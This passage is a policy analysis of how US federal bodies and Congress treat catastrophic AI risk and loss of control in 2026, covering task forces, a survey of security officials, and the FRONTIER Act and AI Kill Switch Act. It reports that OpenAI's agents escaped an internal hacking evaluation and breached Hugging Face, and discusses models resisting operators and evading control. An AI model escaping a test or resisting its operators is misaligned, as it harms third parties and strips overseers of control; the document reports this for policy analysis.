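At the October meeting, the task force also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The first two are largely about misuse. The third could finally give loss of control its own place in a White House report, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean keeping people in control of a model's behaviour, or deciding who gets access to the model and who is liable when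 something goes wrong. If the advisers choose the second meaning, their report could leave out the question of whether a model would resist its operators.

In October, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA also issued voluntary guidance that directly addresses loss of control. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance treats it as an incident when an AI agent acts against its operators' controls without being instructed to, and asks developers to notify the government of such incidents.

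### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell LLP, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division.

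This task force focuses on misuse, and its stated targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other illegal conduct. On the day of the announcement, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging that someone had used generative AI for a large-scale fraud. Bracewell LLP also mentions a case from March about an alleged plot to divert servers containing American AI technology to China.

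Loss of control can be hard to prosecute because most serious crimes require proof of what a person intended or knew. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network without instructions, there may be nobody who intended it, though the developer might still have been reckless or have lied about the incident afterwards. Civil cases often require less proof of intent, and the task force's guidance on judging companies' compliance measures could give developers a reason to supervise their agents more carefully. But the law firm's account of the memorandum doesn't mention AI systems acting on their own.

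The task force has also absorbed an older one, set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The same officials will therefore prosecute people who misuse AI and oversee lawsuits against states that regulate it.

### A survey of current and former officials

On 2 September, the Institute for Security and Technology published its survey of 111 people with experience in national security. Of these, 87 percent had served or were serving in the government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and staff from the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and Congress, as well as some academics and technical experts. Most took the survey online, and 16 answered in interviews.

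Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, wrongly reports that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control. Half of the respondents put the probability at 33 percent or higher, but someone who gives an event a one-in-three chance doesn't expect it to happen.

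The press release also describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", whereas the report usually refers only to AI operating outside human control. An agent that escapes a test for a weekend would fit the report's usual description but not the press release's.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents were imagining a fairly mild loss of control, or at least did not expect a permanent one to kill people on a huge scale. Only 26 percent put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or more. Answers between 1 and 5 percent were common. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

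The respondents worried more about misuse than about loss of control. Asked to rank the greatest threats from AI to national security, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Only 39 percent included people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems, a slow form of loss of control. Federal policy, which the respondents help make, has a similar order of priorities.

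But they had little confidence that anyone could deal with loss of control if it happened. Asked whether operators could detect that an agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48 percent answered that it depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. Several, including one who wrote "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," complained in written answers that the government had no process for deciding how to respond to warning signs.

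The survey's most striking finding compares how much risk respondents saw with how much they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The report and press release both claim that a majority thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | People |
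|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45 percent | 25 |
| In the same range | 16 percent | 9 |
| Lower | 39 percent | 22 |

Thirty-four people, or 61 percent of those who answered both questions, put the risk at or above their limit. They made up only 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. Many of the others had declined to set a limit, and 24 percent of those asked said they were too uncertain to name one. The nine people in the middle row chose ranges rather than exact numbers, so they may have put the risk below their limit.

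The sample has other weaknesses. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and referrals from them, sending 350 invitations and paying $150 for each completed survey. People who think AI is important were probably more likely to accept, and 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative, so the survey can't show what the typical American security official believes. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns on the dangers of AI and runs a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with the questions and analysis, which should have limited any bias in the wording.

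Respondents were probably less worried than they would be now, because the survey closed on 15 July, before the public had heard of that summer's incidents. This makes it a useful baseline for a later survey of the same people.

### Is coming second more dangerous?

Clayton has explained why the administration doesn't want to slow down. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that the leading country could deal with them better.

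This is a good argument about misuse, because a lead over China, like the early access in the June order, gives Americans time to fix flaws before an enemy can exploit them.

The argument for staying ahead is much weaker when the risk is loss of control. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, the country that builds it first is the first to have the problem. Being ahead helps only if the leading country uses some of its lead to learn how to control its systems, and a country afraid of coming second has a reason to use its lead to go faster instead.

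Democrats in Congress criticised the task force. Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. These objections don't rebut Clayton's argument, because a permanent agency with strong legal powers could also decide that the country must come first.

A better reply appears in the foreword to the September survey, published a month before Clayton's remarks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, argue that the United States should build up its ability to test AI systems rather than put more resources into a race that everyone is already running. Without that ability, they write, releasing models faster just means "finding out the hard way". The employees' open letter went further and asked the government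 to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development. That would keep one country from having to slow down alone, but other governments would have to agree, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

How long the United States could spend testing models without losing first place depends on the size of its lead, and estimates of that lead differ. The testing centre at NIST found in May that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. If that is right, American companies could delay a model for several months of testing and still be first. But the Stanford AI Index, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. If the lead is that small, even a short delay might put the United States in second place, and Clayton would have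 to show that being second for a few months is more dangerous than releasing a model nobody has had time to test.

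## Bills in Congress on catastrophic risk from frontier models

Congress has passed no law that regulates frontier models. Its one statute on catastrophic risk, from 2022, imposes duties only on federal agencies. But members of Congress have treated AI catastrophe as a separate subject since 2023, and by autumn 2026 they had introduced several bills on it.

### Forums, then a framework

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums. One covered the workforce, and another covered high-impact uses of AI, such as lending and health care, where bias is a major concern. A separate forum on 6 December was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its guests disagreed about whether such scenarios were realistic. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern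 AI, had warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, thought such fears were overblown.

The four hosts kept these divisions in the roadmap they published in May 2024, with separate chapters for the workforce, high-impact uses and AI risks. They left it to the Senate's committees to write the laws.

By then four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had proposed a narrower framework. Their April 2024 proposal dealt only with "extreme" risks, meaning the risk that AI would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack. It would have covered models that were general-purpose or meant for a field such as bioengineering, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training such a model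 and get a licence before releasing it.

The framework was much stricter than Biden's order, which only required reports. It was also narrower, because the four dangers it covered are all kinds of misuse. The senators turned it into a bill in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and the bill expired.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It dealt mainly with model safety and AI's effects on the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced a separate bill on catastrophic risk alone, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

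The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
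- evading the control of its developer or user

The threshold of fifty people is low compared with the 2022 Act, which covers events that set back civilisation, but it gives companies and officials a definite criterion. The third item also covers loss of control, which the senators' 2024 framework left out.

The words "a single incident" largely exclude bias and job loss. A hiring tool can reject 100,000 qualified people one at a time without causing anything a regulator would call an incident, and lost wages are not property damage in the ordinary sense.

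The bill's duties depend on a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, must publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to check continually whether their precautions are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

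The same commentary supports the lack of a revenue requirement for the lowest tier. Under the June draft, a rich laboratory without revenue could have trained frontier models and had no obligations to the government. The July bill only partly fixes this. A laboratory without revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends, and if it never releases a model, it would only have to report incidents, since it would have no release report to publish.

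The verification organisations are the most original part of the bill. The Commerce Department would license them, and they would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. Auditors are usually tempted to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them, and this rule gives them a strong reason not to be.

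It would be harder for the verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions are acceptable. Under the bill, they are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. RAND could not find a sound estimate of the probability of catastrophe when it studied AI on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. A verifier will know much more about a particular model than RAND did, but may still have to weigh a fairly clear commercial benefit against a risk whose probability nobody knows.

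The bill has two other weaknesses. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, may raise the thresholds but not lower them, however efficient training becomes. The under secretary also appears in the bill mostly through a definition, and none of the bill's nine sections is devoted to setting up or funding the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism in its title.

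The secretary of commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

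No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This would make it harder for the government to suspend Anthropic's models again, as it did in June, though an official could still do so under export law by giving a reason other than catastrophe.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). This much simpler bill would require companies to be able to turn their systems off and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

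| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Over $100 million of computing at American cloud prices |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model, with extra duties for larger ones | Those that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| Main duties | Reports on new models; for larger developers, a safety framework and outside checks | Keep the ability to cut off users, stop the system answering, and shut it down |
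| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Department in charge | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| When it can intervene | Before harm, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | After a covered incident |
| Highest civil penalties | $1 million a day for each violation; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million for breaking an emergency order |

The two size thresholds are closer than they look. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rent falls to $1, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶. So as computing gets cheaper, larger training runs fall below the dollar threshold. But Homeland Security would have to revise the bill's definitions every year, and unlike the official in the FRONTIER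 Act, it could lower the threshold.

The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. Homeland Security might order a shutdown because a model had started to resist its operators, and the developer could reply that the FRONTIER Act allows only Commerce to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophe.

### Would either bill have reached the July breach?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's text makes this doubtful.

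OpenAI would almost certainly be big enough, but the bill applies to particular systems. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The unreleased model would fall outside the definition because it is not offered to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol might too, because the $500 million has to come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that wording could exclude a model released in 2026 until 2027, since it earned nothing in 2025. A court might instead add up everything the company earned from systems of this kind, which is surely what the sponsors meant.

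The larger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

Homeland Security could counter that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which need not take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could say that the evaluation was still running and that the break-in was part of it. The wording probably favors OpenAI, although a court might hesitate to accept an attack on a third party's computers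 as a test.

Some exclusion for testing is necessary because testers provoke models into deceiving them and resisting shutdown to learn how to prevent such behavior. If every successful provocation counted as an incident, a company could report fewer incidents by testing less. But Congress could protect testers by excluding only what stays inside the test environment, so that an escape would still count.

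The FRONTIER Act handles this better. It requires developers to report "loss of control" of a model, even during tests, and to state whether the incident involved internal use. It exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to produce it. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that leave a test and attack another company would fit almost any definition. OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said this was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

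The FRONTIER Act would probably have achieved only reporting. The secretary could have suspended the model only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one software company falls far short of that. The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold for intervention but probably excludes this event.

Two bills would let victims sue by making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bills are Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy.

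Hawley also has a stricter bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some of the tests would be classified. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because oversight there would be in the open, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus" (speech quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

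The most restrictive bill, from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency could protect the public.

### Preemption

The FRONTIER Act's worst political problem is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws, so overriding them could leave the public with less protection than some states now provide.

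In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). He is right, because a state law stays in force until a court or Congress overrides it. But the threat of a lawsuit can still lead a state to reconsider its law. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice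 Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The White House did not always need to sue to stop a state AI bill. In February it sent a letter calling a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", although the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

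In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected that technology companies would use the clause to attack other state laws in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

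The July bill is narrower than the draft. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the people who deploy and use AI, protect minors, and enforce general laws. The sponsors' summary mentions no three-year limit, so the ban might last longer than the one in the draft.

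On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so that it would override weaker state laws but let states keep more protective ones. She has published a summary but not the new text.

Fiefia's Utah bill shows how a floor might work. It gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, so the federal deadline would presumably override it. It also let whistleblowers sue, and that right could survive if the federal law offered them less. But if a state required faster reports from fewer companies, it might take years of litigation to settle whether its law was more protective.

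Technology companies want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads their trade group CCIA, said that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it because it would leave state laws protecting minors in place.

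The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of the saving is extra tax revenue and depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. Even if those assumptions are right, a law that overrides a few states' rules on frontier developers would bring only a small part of that saving.

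### Everyday harms for the states, catastrophe for Washington

Fiefia has proposed that states keep control of matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

There is a good case for regulating catastrophic risk federally and leaving discrimination to the states. A pathogen released in Ohio would spread beyond the state, and state governments have no classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to use in testing models. Developers also train each model once for the whole country, so fifty different sets of safety tests would be wasteful. But when someone is unfairly refused an apartment or a job, the harm is to a particular person in a particular place, and state courts and civil rights agencies are used to handling such cases.

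The argument for keeping states from regulating catastrophic risk assumes that Congress will act. Until it does, keeping them out would remove the main binding rules that exist. Fiefia seems to recognize this, since he plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah next session.

The administration hasn't respected the division either. Federal officials attacked Colorado's original law even though it was about discrimination in everyday decisions, a subject states would handle under that division. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override a law like Colorado's.

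The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what Fiefia wants, but it is unclear exactly which state rules it would forbid. States could still require employers to check their hiring software for bias, because employers deploy the software rather than develop it. It is less clear that states could require the software's developer to hire an outside auditor. The sponsors' summary puts "catastrophic-risk" before "transparency" in its list of forbidden subjects, and a court would have to decide whether the term also limits "third-party auditing". If it doesn't, a bill about catastrophic risk could weaken protection against bias. Congress could prevent this by repeating "catastrophic-risk" before "third-party auditing".

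### Separate bills on civil rights and jobs

The main civil rights bill is H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced in December 2025. It would prohibit discrimination by algorithms in important decisions such as hiring, housing and credit. The ban would include disparate impact, a theory of discrimination that Trump has told agencies to abandon. Independent evaluators would have to check these algorithms before and after companies deploy them. The Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce the law, and individuals could sue.

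Clarke's bill and the FRONTIER Act both demand outside checks but have almost nothing else in common. Clarke's bill covers systems used for important decisions about people, so it could apply to a small lender's scoring formula but not to a frontier model that nobody uses for such decisions. One person's unfair rejection can be enough for a lawsuit under her bill, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt.

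The bills on jobs would mostly provide money or set up studies. In July 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff, with revenue tied to the depreciation of AI data centres. He and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also want a commission to work out what Congress should do for workers as AI changes the job market, but neither proposal would require AI developers to change their models.

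Congress's committee system helps keep catastrophic risk, bias and job loss separate, because a committee that hears about bioweapons may never have to weigh them against lost jobs. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the Speaker sent that bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. An AI whistleblower bill, which could help expose problems of any of the three kinds, went to the Education and the Workforce Committee because it protects employees.

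### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 of the House's 435 seats and 56 of the Senate's 100. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though that figure combines worries about dangerous models and electricity bills.

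Even with these large majorities, Democrats need Republican votes to pass most bills. Getting past a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they need four Republicans there. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In September, Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

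The elections have already changed the FRONTIER Act. Trahan is preparing a version that would set a federal minimum that state laws could exceed, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Letting states go further would please Democrats who disliked the original, but Republicans have less reason to vote for a bill that leaves companies with both federal and state rules. Judging by the numbers, she can probably pass the bill in the House without Obernolte but will need Republicans like him later.

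Lieu also wants minimum standards, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

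Democrats have not agreed on who in Congress should be in charge of AI. Some want a select committee, which could consider catastrophic risk, bias and job loss together. Incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction.

One way to get Trump's signature would be to build on the framework he sent Congress in March. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's requests as protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. None of these is about catastrophic risk, so Democrats might have to attach their rules for frontier models to a bill about everyday harms, after three years in which Congress mostly kept the two apart. At the debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a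 comprehensive AI law within a year.

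## Who pressed for separate treatment, and whether it crowds out other harms

One explanation for why the federal government treats AI catastrophe separately is that a small, well-funded network of people who feared extinction persuaded officials to take it up. Another is that existing laws and agencies already covered bias and job loss, so officials had to build something new only for catastrophe. Both explanations are partly right. Critics also claim that attention to catastrophe has come at the expense of bias and job loss, and researchers have tested part of that claim.

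### The extinction statement and the fellows

In 2023 hundreds of researchers, investors and academics, along with the heads of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Lennard (2026) quotes it in full in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept. The comparison put AI among the hazards that the 2022 Act on global catastrophic risk covers and that disaster planners and security officials deal with. The statement did not mention discrimination or jobs.

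Company leaders could also make their case to Congress directly. When the Senate began its listening sessions on AI in September 2023, technology executives dominated the guest list. They told senators they supported regulation, though critics doubted the executives meant it.

People worried about catastrophic AI risk also had a less visible kind of influence, through staffing. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying more than a dozen fellows to work on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer lead on AI, each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow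 had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics in Politico's report feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

The table shows some of the foundation's spending. The figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) and from grant records, Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

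| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 | Almost all of the centre's funding |
| Technology policy fellowship | $2.9 million | 2022 cohort | Training and full-time posts in AI or biosecurity policy |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | For RAND's president to spend at his discretion |

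In 2022 the five biggest technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) together paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. But these sums don't show who had more influence, because an aide who helps draft a bill in a senator's office may well have more than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

Lazzaro called the operation covert, which is a bit of an overstatement because the organisation publishes its grants. The arrangement was also legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits and universities lend people to the government while keeping them on their own payroll.

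It is hard to tell what funders gain from such an arrangement, as one case shows. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the 1970 law to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, also from CSET. Moskovitz had just invested in Anthropic. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

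A better criticism is that a donor who pays for most of the training and research in a small field influences who gets considered for such jobs. The donor doesn't need to give anyone instructions, because the people with the right experience will often share the donor's priorities already.

Private money also reached officials who worked on other AI concerns. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months later, that office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the Biden administration's main statement on algorithmic discrimination. Outside funding therefore can't by itself explain why an office favours one concern over another.

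### RAND's part in the 2023 order

Matheny went on to run RAND. In June 2023, four months before Biden signed the executive order on AI, he testified to the House Science Committee (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), so some of RAND's advice was public from the start.

The most detailed list of claims about RAND's role comes from an opponent of the order. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, told Matheny that RAND had apparently played "an outsized role" in the drafting, above all in section 4, which contained the reporting duty and the weapons tests. He gave several reasons:

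- Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped with it.
- Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied the White House with substantial written drafts.
- The order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in Senate testimony that September.

A RAND spokesperson had described a smaller role, saying the work consisted of initial recommendations for some provisions. The six matching recommendations are some evidence of RAND's influence, but by September the White House had already obtained testing promises from companies and said it was working on an order. It may have been considering some of Alstott's ideas before he testified.

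Cruz also pointed to conflicts of interest. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. The timing somewhat weakens the point about money. Open Philanthropy awarded $10.5 million of it in October, the month Biden signed the order, so that grant can hardly have paid for much of the drafting, though the remaining $5.5 million could have. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $2.5 million for a policy training programme and a research fund.

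Views of the danger differed within RAND. Some RAND staff helped with an order that listed evasion of human control as a danger. A year later, the RAND team that assessed global catastrophes for Homeland Security dismissed the idea of AI taking control from humanity.

By February 2024 the House Science Committee had also raised doubts about the quality of AI safety research, in a letter to NIST about research partners for its new AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), the committee wrote that methods for making AI safe, and claims about the technology itself, were contested and lacked scientific validity. Data & Society itself concluded that NIST should build methods that were scientifically sound and protected people's rights.

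The government's own advisers wanted something similar. *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, recommended that the country lead in measuring AI's effects on society, with attention to "underrepresented and historically marginalized communities". Officials therefore knew that one testing centre could have worked on both these effects and national security, but they gave priority to national security.

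### Two concerns with laws and one without

The funded network can't have caused the original separation. In 2016, the Obama White House covered jobs in a separate report and gave general AI a few paragraphs. Open Philanthropy's first recorded funding for CSET came three years later.

Existing law explains much of that arrangement. If a landlord's software unfairly rejects a tenant, the Department of Housing and Urban Development can apply the Fair Housing Act, whether or not the landlord used a computer. A worker replaced by a machine can turn to unemployment insurance and retraining programs, which the Department of Labor already oversees. The help may be inadequate, but the worker knows roughly where to apply. But before 2023, no agency was responsible for asking whether a company's model could help someone make a pathogen.

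President Biden used the Defense Production Act to fill that gap, which would hardly have covered questions about hiring. So once the White House decided to act on catastrophic risk, it had a legal reason to treat that risk separately, whoever was advising it.

The change of government in 2025 offers a rough test of the two explanations. The new administration had little sympathy for people who feared extinction, and it revoked the order that RAND had helped with. If the network's access had been the only cause, federal work on dangerous models should have largely stopped. Instead, with the gap still there and the danger easier to see, officials kept the testing centre and set up a new review in June 2026, after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking.

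But the gap alone doesn't explain why officials acted, because it already existed in 2016, when they thought they could wait. Most likely, existing law made it natural to handle catastrophic risk separately, more capable models made the matter urgent, and the network influenced when officials acted and what they wrote in section 4. It helped that people with drafts and trained staff were already in Washington when officials decided they needed both.

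### The distraction charge

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms was already common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people judge risks in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The *Washington Post* published a similar article a week later, calling the danger purely hypothetical. The paper replies that a large enough harm deserves attention even when it is unlikely.

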